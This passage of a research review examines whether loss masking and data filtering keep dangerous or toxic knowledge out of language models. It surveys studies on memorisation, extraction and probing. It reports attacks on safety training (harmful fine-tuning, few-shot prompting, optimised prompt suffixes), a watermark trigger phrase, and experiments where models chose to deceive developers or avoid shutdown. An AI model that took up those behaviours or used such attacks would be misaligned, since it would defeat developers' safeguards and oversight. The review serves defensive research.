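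This shows that models can act on descriptions without demonstrations, but the training text stated each fact outright, and the models learned to predict it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could learn facts that the training text only implied. They were concerned that a developer might redact a hazardous fact everywhere but leave hints to it scattered across other documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with codenames such as "City 50337". No training document said that City 50337 was Paris, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km from the codenamed place it was paired with. When asked directly which city a codename stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

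These hints were ordinary training targets. Placeholders and document filters could leave similar hints in place, so the result is a problem for every method that removes explicit statements and provides little evidence about masking in particular.

Another experiment by Treutlein and colleagues is more relevant because it used a loss mask. They trained only on the assistant's replies, which made the user's questions context-only text. A typical question imported a function with a meaningless name, such as "kwoats", and asked for its value at −75. The model had to predict only the answer, −19. After training on 19 such functions, GPT-3.5 could often write a correct definition when given just the name. It could also work backwards from an output to a possible input, although it had seen inputs only in the questions. The masked words clearly did leave something in the weights, namely a link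 between each name and a rule.

But the useful information was in the answers, which were training targets. A developer who masks dangerous details would be masking the part that corresponds to the answers. The experiment also gives little evidence that a model can write a masked name, because the researchers tested this only with multiple-choice questions that listed the names. The inputs were ordinary integers that the model already knew how to write.

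Performance was uneven. The models could often define $x - 1$ but never $x + 5$. They also relied heavily on what they already knew. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to choose Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. This is somewhat reassuring, since a dangerous technical detail is usually not something a model would guess from prior knowledge. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and both models are now several generations old, so their failures in 2024 are weak evidence about current models.

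Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the SLUNG paper.) They froze the model's weights and trained a single vector, which they added to the activations only at the codename. This was enough for the model to identify functions and cities. A vector at that position can get a training signal only from the tokens after it, so the experiment shows how much information the losses on later tokens can attach to a word that the model only reads.

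Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that this works because the model already has a concept, such as Tokyo, and the vector only has to link the codename to it. If they are right, the analogy with masking is weak for a model trained with masking from the start, because it has no complete concept of the forbidden subject beyond whatever it has learned from unmasked text. The analogy is better when a developer applies masking late, to a model that already knows the subject.

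### What harmless words require

Someone who trusts masking can accept that a signal gets through and still doubt that it carries dangerous details. In the example sentence, the model's hidden state at "water" helps predict "so it rises", but those words would follow just as naturally from "rye and milk weekly". A model that represents only "feeding instructions" predicts them equally well, so training doesn't favor encoding the ingredients.

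Information theory puts a limit on this. Let $M$ be the masked passage, $C$ the text before it and $U$ the unmasked text after it. Let $H$ be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach on $U$. Reading the masked passage can lower that loss by at most

$$H(U \mid C) - H(U \mid C, M) = I(M; U \mid C)$$

which is the mutual information between the masked passage and the later text, given what came before. If the later text does not depend on a detail, then representing that detail does not lower the loss.

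A detail that matters later in a text doesn't have to end up in the weights. When the model predicts "so it rises", it can see "flour and water daily" in its context, so it needs to be able to read the instructions but gains almost nothing from remembering them. Remembering would help with a document that mentions a starter, leaves out the feeding, and then talks about sacks from the mill. But a model trained with placeholders could learn from that document too. On this argument, masking mostly adds skill at reading about the subject, compared with token removal.

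Consistent with this, Rathi and Radford found that small models trained with token filtering could identify medical text but were much worse than the baseline at telling neurology from infectious disease. The models seem to have learned roughly what medical text looks like but little about its content.

The argument is less reassuring when the unmasked text describes many consequences of the masked details. Suppose a baking manual masks the proportions of flour and water but leaves in the troubleshooting notes, which say whether each dough came out stiff or runny. To predict those notes, the model has to learn how the proportions affect the dough. As in the functions experiment, it reads the inputs and has to predict the outputs, and GPT-3.5 could sometimes work out the functions from such data. Removing the tokens would hide the inputs, so the model couldn't connect them to the outputs.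 Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their classifier looks for medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for the text that builds medical ability. Any such classifier will miss some influential text, and under masking the model learns to predict that text with the details that explain it still in context.

A model can also give an attacker a head start without having memorised any facts. If it has already learned to read the subject's vocabulary, fine-tuning mainly has to teach it when to write those words. This may be why Rathi and Radford's largest masked model needed only about a quarter as much medical text as the model trained with placeholders to catch up with the baseline, though a store of hidden facts could also explain that ratio.

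An experiment with invented facts could test whether masked models' head start in recovery comes from stored details or only from skill at reading. Researchers would mask the same details in two sets of documents and train one model on each. The harmless text that follows would depend on the details in only one set. If masked models store details because later words depend on them, the model trained on that set should recover them faster. If the head start is only skill at reading, the two models should recover them at about the same speed.

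## The view that toxic style and dangerous knowledge behave differently

Masking may affect a model's hostile tone differently from its knowledge of the masked facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on some content than on other content. They base this on a distinction between knowledge, such as scientific or engineering facts, and propensities, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way, such as toxicity, attempts to comply with harmful requests, and alignment with a particular set of principles.

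A model trained on no text about baking can't state how much flour a starter needs, or any other quantity in the recipe, until someone supplies each figure. But it could probably learn to answer in the cheerful voice of a baking blog from a handful of examples, because its training data includes cheerful writing on other subjects and it only needs to learn when to use that voice. A toxic style may be similarly easy to learn. Rude characters in novels, quoted threats in court reports and articles about online abuse can all get through a toxicity filter, and they contain most of what a model needs to write an insult.

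If the hypothesis is right, a filtered model might turn toxic under fine-tuning about as fast as a masked one. The evidence so far comes from filtered models and supports a weaker version of the hypothesis better than the strong one.

### Safety after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues proposed the distinction to explain conflicting results. Their filtered models resisted long retraining on biology, but two other groups had found that filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models less safe.

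One of those groups (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Pretraining*) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same data. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and varied how they treated the unsafe text. Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, nearly all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals even though the problems are unrelated to safety, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

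| Pretraining data | Compliance after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All the text, safe and unsafe | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them, and conclude that "safety is not about censorship". A general loss of ability can't explain this, since the filtered model averaged 42.7% on standard benchmarks and the unfiltered one 42.8%.

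The rest of the table supports a somewhat different conclusion, that a model may need to understand harm in order to avoid it but may not need to read the original harmful text to understand it. The large gains came from safe text *about* harm. One rewritten example turns a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The model with 20.0% compliance learned from the safe text plus material like this.

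Only the first two rows test the effect of the harmful text itself, and they differ by five percentage points. The contrast between those two datasets was also weak, because much of the web text came from a collection selected for educational value and most of it scored 0 to begin with. Instruction tuning then exposed both models to harmful requests before the test.

Maini and colleagues reduced compliance further, to about 8%, by scattering a warning tag through unsafe passages during pretraining. At generation time, a search procedure drops candidate continuations that make the tag likely. When they introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, compliance was about 30%. This is good evidence that early training matters, but the search procedure is part of the defence, and someone who has the weights can generate text without it.

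In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) continued this work with models of the same size. They began with only safe text and added the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or never. With ordinary sampling, the models that never got this extra material were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that got it after 20% or 60% were the safest. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that adding the material earlier also meant using more of it, but the amount can't fully explain the results, because the models that got the most were not the safest. As in the earlier paper, the comparison is mostly between safe text with and without good examples of handling harm, so it provides little evidence about raw toxic text.

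### A cleaner direction for toxicity

Li and colleagues used raw toxic text in their 4chan experiments. They argue that when a model represents toxicity more distinctly, developers can suppress it without disturbing much else.

Some overlap between concepts is unavoidable. If a model has to represent $N$ features as directions in a space with only $M$ dimensions, and $N$ is larger than $M$, then the largest overlap between any feature and its closest neighbour is at least

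$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that two features share a direction. Their toy transformer had 12 features and 4 dimensions, which gives a minimum of 0.43. In practice its ordinary features overlapped by about 0.8. The more toxicity overlaps with another feature, the more pushing a model away from toxicity also pushes it away from something unrelated.

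The effect on real models was large. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings, for a model trained on clean text and a model trained on data that was 10% 4chan. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common post-training method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
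|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out much more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic than it under every treatment. The DPO result is the most striking, because the preference data was general and DPO barely helped the clean model. Strong steering, however, raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. The benefit of toxic data was also limited, since steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

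These results show what a cooperative developer can achieve. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompt suffixes. Without steering, the attack succeeded 82% of the time against the 4chan model and 80% against the clean one, so a better representation of toxicity gave no protection by itself. With strong steering, the rates fell to 38.5% and 46%. A distinct toxicity direction might even help an attacker who has the weights, since steering towards toxicity should be about as easy as steering away from it.

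It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to a masked model. The models in this study learned to predict the toxic words, which seems to have affected the toxicity direction. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens that this direction most promotes, about 11 were toxic in the model with the most 4chan data, compared with about 6 in the clean model. A masked model isn't trained to predict such words, so it might learn to recognise toxicity along a direction that has less to do with producing it. Wang and colleagues' probes suggest that masked models recognise toxicity well. If DPO works because the model recognises toxicity, masking could provide Li and colleagues' benefit without the initial rise in toxicity. Researchers could test this by applying the same DPO to a masked model and an unmasked one.

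### The reply, and an attack on a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues accept that understanding harm can help a model avoid it, but only for propensities. Their biology models were safer because they lacked dangerous knowledge, so they didn't need to be taught to handle it responsibly. A model can't reveal a fact it never learned, even if it complies with a request for it. Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment fits this view, since models trained without medical terms still learned to refuse medical questions.

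O'Brien and colleagues tested the other half of their hypothesis by attacking two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, a standard one and one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for five passes (1,218 steps). GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 new requests.

Averaged over several versions with and without other defences, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. They were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompting, in which the attacker puts examples of compliance in the prompt without changing the weights. Circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, worked much better than filtering. In the biology experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning quickly overcame circuit breaking, but filtering remained effective.

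This fits both the hypothesis and the results from Maini and colleagues. The filtered model did slightly worse after harmless fine-tuning in one study and slightly better after harmful fine-tuning in the other. The simplest reading is that filtering this kind of text made little difference.

But the attack is limited evidence about toxicity, because it measured compliance with harmful requests and not how readily either model would write abuse. Both models had learned to refuse such requests during instruction tuning, and fine-tuning on compliant answers may mainly have undone that training. If both models began complying early in the run, a comparison at the end would also miss any difference in how quickly they did so.

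The contrast with biology is also hard to interpret because the two sets of experiments used different models, tests and filters. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions. The models in the compliance test had 1.7 billion parameters, had gone through safety training and produced free-form answers for a judge to grade. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. A fairer test would apply one filter to both kinds of text, train one model on what remained, and then try to recover each with the same amount of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, which seems about right given this evidence.

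The categories also overlap. The judge in the compliance test graded both whether a response attempted to help and how well it succeeded, and only the attempt is purely a matter of propensity. A filtered model that complies with a request about something missing from its training data will produce a confident but useless answer. Toxicity also involves some knowledge. A model can build an ordinary insult from common words, but it can't produce a particular forum's coded slurs and running jokes without exposure to them. We expect filtering to work about as well for those parts of toxic text as it does for biology.

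### Data can change a propensity

The strong version of the hypothesis, that a model's propensities are much the same whatever data it is trained on, is probably wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues, including O'Brien, tested how text about AI affects a model's behavior when it is told that it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving a developer or avoiding shutdown. The model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time after training on ordinary web data, compared with 31% after training on data without most discussion of AI.

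So filtering reduced a propensity substantially, but adding text reduced it further. When invented documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of otherwise unfiltered data, the rate fell to 9%. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. This resembles the results in Maini and colleagues' table, where good examples of handling harm helped more than the absence of harmful text.

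Filtering helped less after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the filtered one 28%, so the gap had narrowed from 14 percentage points to about 6. Tice and colleagues' pretraining methods also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples starts behaving badly in general. The models did keep their good tendencies after harmless fine-tuning, though, so not every change to the weights brings the bad behaviour back.

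All of this fits the weaker version of the hypothesis. Pretraining data affects a model's default behavior but seems to have much less effect on how far a small amount of targeted fine-tuning can move it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that every model they tested became misaligned after training on the same harmful dataset. They note that earlier work has linked this misalignment to persona-like representations, where fine-tuning might lower the loss by amplifying a harmful persona already in the model. A toxicity filter is unlikely to remove every such persona, since a model can learn what a villain is like from non-toxic fiction.

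Tice and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about misaligned AI, and the results affect how to read the SLUNG experiments. Before post-training, the model chose misaligned actions 51% of the time when these documents appeared throughout training, and 74% of the time when a tenth as much of this text appeared only at the very end. After post-training, the rates under the prompt for good behaviour were 21% and 43%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, so the early exposure looked almost beneficial. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a bad tendency easier to remove later, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

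Wang and colleagues introduced their toxic posts near the end of training. If toxic text works like text about misaligned AI, it would affect the model's default behaviour most at that stage, so their masked model's low toxicity is a little more impressive than it looks. However, the text about misaligned AI in Tice and colleagues' study was an ordinary training target, and late exposure may have a different effect when the text is masked.

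### What a toxic masked model would show

Suppose someone fine-tunes a masked model on a few hundred toxic posts and it quickly starts writing abuse. It would be natural to conclude that the model had stored a toxic style while reading masked text. How strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on what a model with nothing stored would do:

$$\frac{P(\text{stored} \mid \text{fast})}{P(\text{not stored} \mid \text{fast})} = \frac{P(\text{fast} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{fast} \mid \text{not stored})} \times \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{not stored})}$$

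Here "stored" means exposure to the masked text left the style in the weights, and "fast" means the model turned toxic quickly. The filtered model gives an estimate of how likely fast recovery is when nothing was stored.

Fast recovery of a toxic style is weak evidence that a model had stored it, while fast recovery of obscure facts could be strong evidence. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model with a stored style recovers it quickly 95% of the time and a filtered model does so 90% of the time. Someone who thought storage and filtering equally likely should respond to fast recovery by raising the probability of storage from 50% to only 51%. For a technical subject that filtered models relearn quickly only 10% of the time, the same observation would raise it to about 90%.

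This doesn't make a masked model safe. If a filtered model also turns toxic quickly, an attacker can get abusive output from either model, and neither masking nor filtering gives the developer much protection. Whether the style came from masked text then matters less, because removing that text would not have stopped the attacker.

A more sensitive test would use the parts of a style that a model can't infer. Researchers could invent harmless insults, such as "you soggy crumpet", and put them only in masked passages. They would then fine-tune the masked model and a filtered one on ordinary rudeness that contains none of the invented insults. Both models would presumably become rude. If only the masked model used the invented insults, it must have kept something specific from text that it processed but was never trained to predict.

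No published study seems to have fine-tuned masked models on toxic text. Wang and colleagues masked toxic text but did not attack the resulting models, while Rathi and Radford attacked masked models but studied medicine. The closest experiment, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, masked a marker word. The models with and without the mask were equally clean before fine-tuning on risky advice, which is another reason not to rely on scores under ordinary prompts.

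## Whether text never used as a target can still be generated

The simplest test for a latent capability is to prompt the model for it. If a masked model can generate a passage that appeared only as context during training, an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. This should be rare according to the gradient argument, since training never raises the score of the actual next word at a masked position.

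Most of the evidence comes from research on privacy and copyright, where the concern is that a model will reproduce its training data. A model that generates text it supposedly never learned to predict may have been trained on an unmasked copy, or may have learned the text in earlier training or from the unmasked words around it.

### A private email signature

Kosireddy and Lucas ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. In 100 of the emails, they replaced the sign-off with the signature of an invented person, Blizzard T. Husky, including a phone number and an email address. They trained one model on the signature normally and masked the loss on the signature for the other.

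In a second experiment, they inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and ended each email with a sentence announcing a watermark. An owner can use such a trigger to prove that a copied model is theirs. They masked only the trigger phrase. They drew 100 samples for each test after one pass over the data and again after three.

| Test | Normal, 1 pass | Masked, 1 pass | Normal, 3 passes | Masked, 3 passes |
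|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the signature, given its opening | 86% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Writes the signature, given a blank prompt | 15% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Writes the trigger phrase, given a blank prompt | 1% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Writes the watermark, given the trigger phrase | 14% | 33% | 75% | 89% |

The masked models never wrote the signature or the three-word trigger phrase, but they did respond to the phrase, so their weights held something specific about it. They also responded more reliably than the normal models did, though Kosireddy and Lucas caution that this advantage may come from their settings and small samples.

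The signature was almost certainly never a target, because the person was invented and the mask covered every copy. But the zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers counted only complete, word-for-word copies and the prompt supplied just 11 of the signature's 59 tokens. A model that predicted each of the other 48 tokens correctly 90% of the time would produce the whole signature in only about 0.6% of samples. Nothing suggests that the masked model was that accurate, but counting how often it produced the phone number would have been a more sensitive test.

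The signature also came at the end of the email, with little or nothing after it to predict, so this experiment is close to a test of filtering. The trigger phrase is more informative because ordinary text followed it, but even the normal model wrote it in only 6 of 100 samples, so the mask had less to prevent.

Someone with the weights could also look for the trigger by trying phrases and watching for the watermark. There are far too many three-word phrases to try them all, but the search would be much easier if the model responded to one or two of the right words. Kosireddy and Lucas leave testing partial phrases to future work.

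### Masking one token in four

A mask can stop recitation even if it covers only a small part of the text. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed the goldfish loss, which masks one token in every $k$ without regard to its meaning. To recite a passage, a model has to get every token right in turn. If it predicts trained tokens with probability $p$ and masked tokens with probability $q$, it reproduces $n$ tokens exactly with probability

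$$p^{\,n(1-1/k)} \, q^{\,n/k}$$

In their example, $p$ is 0.999, and a normally trained model recites 256 tokens 77% of the time. If a third of the tokens are masked and $q$ is 0.95, this falls to about 1%, even though the model still predicts 19 out of 20 masked tokens correctly. The rate falls this far because small errors add up over a long passage. The same model would still recite 16 tokens 75% of the time.

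Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with normal training and none with the method at $k = 4$. They also trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, in which 2,000 Wikipedia passages appeared 50 times each. With $k$ at 3 or 4, its continuations of these passages were mostly no closer to the originals than those of a model that had never seen them.

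When every fourth token was masked, 92.5% of the attempted recitations first went wrong at a masked token, as we would expect. This is good evidence that a model doesn't learn to produce a token just by reading it, even after 50 repetitions.

The goldfish model still reproduced much of the content. Its output scored 75% for similarity in meaning, compared with 97% after normal training and 5% for a model that hadn't seen the text. Hans and colleagues conclude that paraphrases may still leak. This is unsurprising, since three quarters of the tokens were ordinary targets. Developers who mask only scattered keywords run a similar risk, because the rest of each sentence may be enough to teach the model what it means.

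Hans and colleagues also tried a stronger extraction method, a search that keeps 30 candidate continuations at once and looks for the most probable one overall. The model with a third of its tokens masked still resisted extraction, but the search recovered more text when fewer tokens were masked. Ordinary sampling can therefore understate what a model can produce without retraining.

Later work supports the main result in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and masked only about 2% of the tokens. After 128 exposures, the normal 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with most of the original passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

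*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and masked half the tokens from the loss. Exact recitation fell to about the level for text outside the experiment's training set. It rose slightly as the largest model trained, probably because that model had already memorised some of the masked tokens from Wikipedia during its original pretraining.

### Unmasked copies

Masking can also fail when text is duplicated. A news story may appear on dozens of websites, and if each copy has a different mask, the model eventually trains on every word. Hans and colleagues therefore choose which tokens to mask with a fixed function of the preceding words, so the same passage always gets the same mask. They warn that near-duplicates could still leak the masked text.

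Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much near-duplicates matter. They trained GPT-2-style models and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

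The researchers searched the data for a random selection of these and found near-duplicates of each one. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, the new models could complete only about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-1B and found that the memorised text was often licences and other boilerplate, which tends to exist in many slightly different versions.

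Liu and colleagues then exploited this. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, placing random tokens in different positions each time. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could recite the original after fine-tuning on copies in which about half the tokens were random. Each copy revealed little of the text, but every original token was a target many times across the full set. They present this result as a counterexample to the goldfish loss.

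A mask based on a classifier has the same weakness, since the classifier may flag a fact in one document and miss it in another. Suppose it misses 5% of mentions, independently of each other. If a fact appears in 100 documents, the chance that at least one mention escapes the mask is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

and about five escape on average. For a fact that appears in only two documents, the chance is about 10%. A few stray mentions may not be enough to teach a model anything, but widely repeated facts are clearly harder to mask than obscure ones. Token removal and document filtering also suffer from missed mentions, so this isn't a reason to prefer them.

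### Exam questions that the model repeats

In reinforcement learning, a model reads a question, writes an answer and receives a reward. Training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The question is normally only context, so we might not expect the model to learn to write it.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models can repeat training questions that were never used as targets. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which was trained from the Qwen 2.5 base model on public maths questions. They gave it only the first part of its chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each message, and generated 100,000 samples. The model consistently produced a question, some reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions matched training questions word for word.

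Many training questions had also become more probable during reinforcement learning. For some, the probability of the whole question rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Barbero and colleagues find this surprising and do not identify the mechanism.

Earlier training could explain part of this result. For a 40-token question, a probability of $10^{-11}$ means the base model gave each token a probability of about 0.53 on average. That is high for a problem full of arbitrary numbers, so the base model may have seen the question or a close relative before. In a separate experiment on OLMo 2, Barbero and colleagues found that the model was much more likely to reproduce a fine-tuning example if similar examples had appeared earlier in training.

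The model could also have learned the questions from its own answers. In one of the paper's printed examples, the model's answer begins by restating the polynomials it has to divide. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its answers, so rewarding this one would also make the wording of the question more likely. A third possibility is that training on maths made all questions of this kind more probable after the template. Researchers could check this by measuring how much the probability of similar, unseen questions rose.

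It is therefore doubtful that the model learned these questions from context alone. The restated questions matter for masking because text often quotes or summarises what came before. If a developer masks a technical passage but misses a summary of it two paragraphs later, the model learns to write the summary.

The paper also shows that word-for-word comparisons can be misleading. OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice question that matched a training example except for small changes, mostly in the wrong answers. A standard text comparison scored the similarity at 0.70, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for memorisation, while a comparison of meaning gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that text matching undercounts the training data they could extract by at least a factor of ten. Kosireddy and Lucas's zeros come from exact matching, which could have missed near-copies.

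### A marker that the model reads but cannot write

The masked token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* was an invented marker for a "quarantine" mode in which AI systems misbehave. A 120-billion-parameter model read about 300 million tokens of documents describing this mode, with the loss masked on the marker. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the marker in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).

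The model clearly learned to condition on the marker. Without it, the model gave risky advice on about 21% of test questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but hadn't read the documents. With the marker in the prompt, its misbehaviour rose to roughly the other model's level. Without the marker, the model was safer than its unmasked version.

The model understood the marker only crudely, however. After training versions of it on risky advice with reinforcement learning, the researchers told them that they were *not* in the marked mode. All of them still misbehaved at least some of the time. Their behaviour depended more on whether the marker was present than on what the sentence meant.

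We can't tell from this experiment whether the model would ever have written the marker, because the researchers also blocked that token during generation. But some of the models described their own state as "quarantined". The researchers had tried to keep the ordinary word "quarantine" out of the documents, so the models probably didn't copy it from nearby text. They may have inferred it from descriptions of the mode, or the filter may have missed a few documents that contained the word.

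A model could generate a synonym for a masked name or term in the same way. This doesn't show that it could generate a masked passage, because the documents explained the marker in unmasked text, which the model learned normally, whereas a developer who masks a harmful passage also masks the explanation.

### Passwords that training only penalised

Penalising a text can teach a model more about it than masking does. To make a particular password unlikely, the model has to store enough about it to distinguish it from other passwords. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could later use this "negative knowledge" to write the password.

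Roger used the small model Pythia-160M and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. The experiment had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. Training penalised 2,560 particular passwords after "regular", showing each one 60 times.
3. The model learned to write 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalty after "regular" continued for all of them.

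The other 5%, or 128 passwords, only appeared as text to avoid. After "reverse", the model still gave their tokens 13% more probability than chance, on average over eight runs. The passwords were random, so duplicates and earlier training can't explain this result. That makes it the clearest case of a model becoming more likely to write text it was never trained to predict.

The effect was tiny, though, raising the probability of each token from 3.8% to about 4.3%. Over 16 tokens, that makes a password about seven times as likely, but the model would write a given one only about once in $6 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. The effect was also temporary and didn't appear in every Pythia model. It required two different prefix words and a second phase in which half of the network stayed frozen.

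The third phase trained the model to write the other 2,432 passwords, which made it slightly more likely to write the ones it had only learned to avoid. The experiment is therefore closer to fine-tuning recovery than to simply asking the model for hidden text.

The experiment is also stronger evidence about penalties than about masks, because training doesn't directly push the probability of a masked password up or down. Roger points out that someone who can see a model's probabilities could find penalised text by looking for unusually unlikely tokens, a signal that masking doesn't create. In a post about the experiment, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger advises AI developers to limit sensitive information even in examples that they penalise, unless they can show that this effect is very unlikely. This advice would apply to SLUNG's unlikelihood variant and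 to gradient ascent, although neither has been tested in this way.

### From short strings to long passages

None of these experiments masked a page of technical text. The longer a masked passage is, the less likely a model is to recite it word for word. If a model had a 50% chance of guessing each token in a fully masked passage of 200 tokens, it would write the whole passage correctly with a probability of about $10^{-60}$. We should expect almost no recitation of long passages that were never used as targets in training.

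An attacker usually wants the content, not the exact wording. To keep a sourdough starter alive, a baker needs perhaps four details, such as the ingredients and how often to feed it. A model that gets each detail right half the time, independently, would give a completely correct answer about once in 16 attempts. The baker couldn't easily tell which answer was correct, and a filtered model might guess just as well from general knowledge. Asking both models about the content would therefore be a much better test than counting exact copies.

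The goldfish loss results are the most worrying evidence that a model can still learn masked content, but they depend on the unmasked tokens in each passage. Leakage may therefore persist when only keywords are masked, but masking whole passages should prevent most of it.

There seems to be no published case of a model reproducing, without retraining, a long text that demonstrably appeared in its training only as context. Models that repeated long texts could have learned them from near-duplicates, earlier training or their own answers. For a developer who masks whole passages, copies and summaries accidentally left unmasked are probably a bigger risk than the masked text.

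## What probes find inside masked and filtered models

A model that never writes a masked fact might still hold it in its activations, where a probe could detect it. Existing probes of filtered models show that these models can tell medical text from other text, but give much less evidence about whether the models know any medicine.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe takes the hidden state $h$ at a token in one layer and turns it into a probability for each label:

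$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $A$ has one row of weights per label and $b$ is a set of offsets. Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and report the best score, which may be the share of correct labels or, as in Wang and colleagues' test on toxic comments, the AUROC.

A probe may score highly because the hidden states contain the property in question, or because the probe learned the task on its own from its labelled examples. A hidden state usually reveals which word the model is reading, so a probe with enough examples can memorise a label for each word.

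Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorising. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

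| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was hardly better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Even so, the linear probe scored 71% on a task with no pattern to find.

Control tasks are only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't behave like language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that looked least selective on a control task looked most selective on the paper's other tests.

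Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, suggest measuring how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small block at full cost. Both of them train a probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total cost is

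$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}\big(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}} \mid h_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_s$ is the number of labels sent after $s$ blocks, and $\theta_s$ is the probe trained on those labels. If the hidden states make the labels easy to read, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is small. Excess description length applies much the same idea to fine-tuning a whole model.

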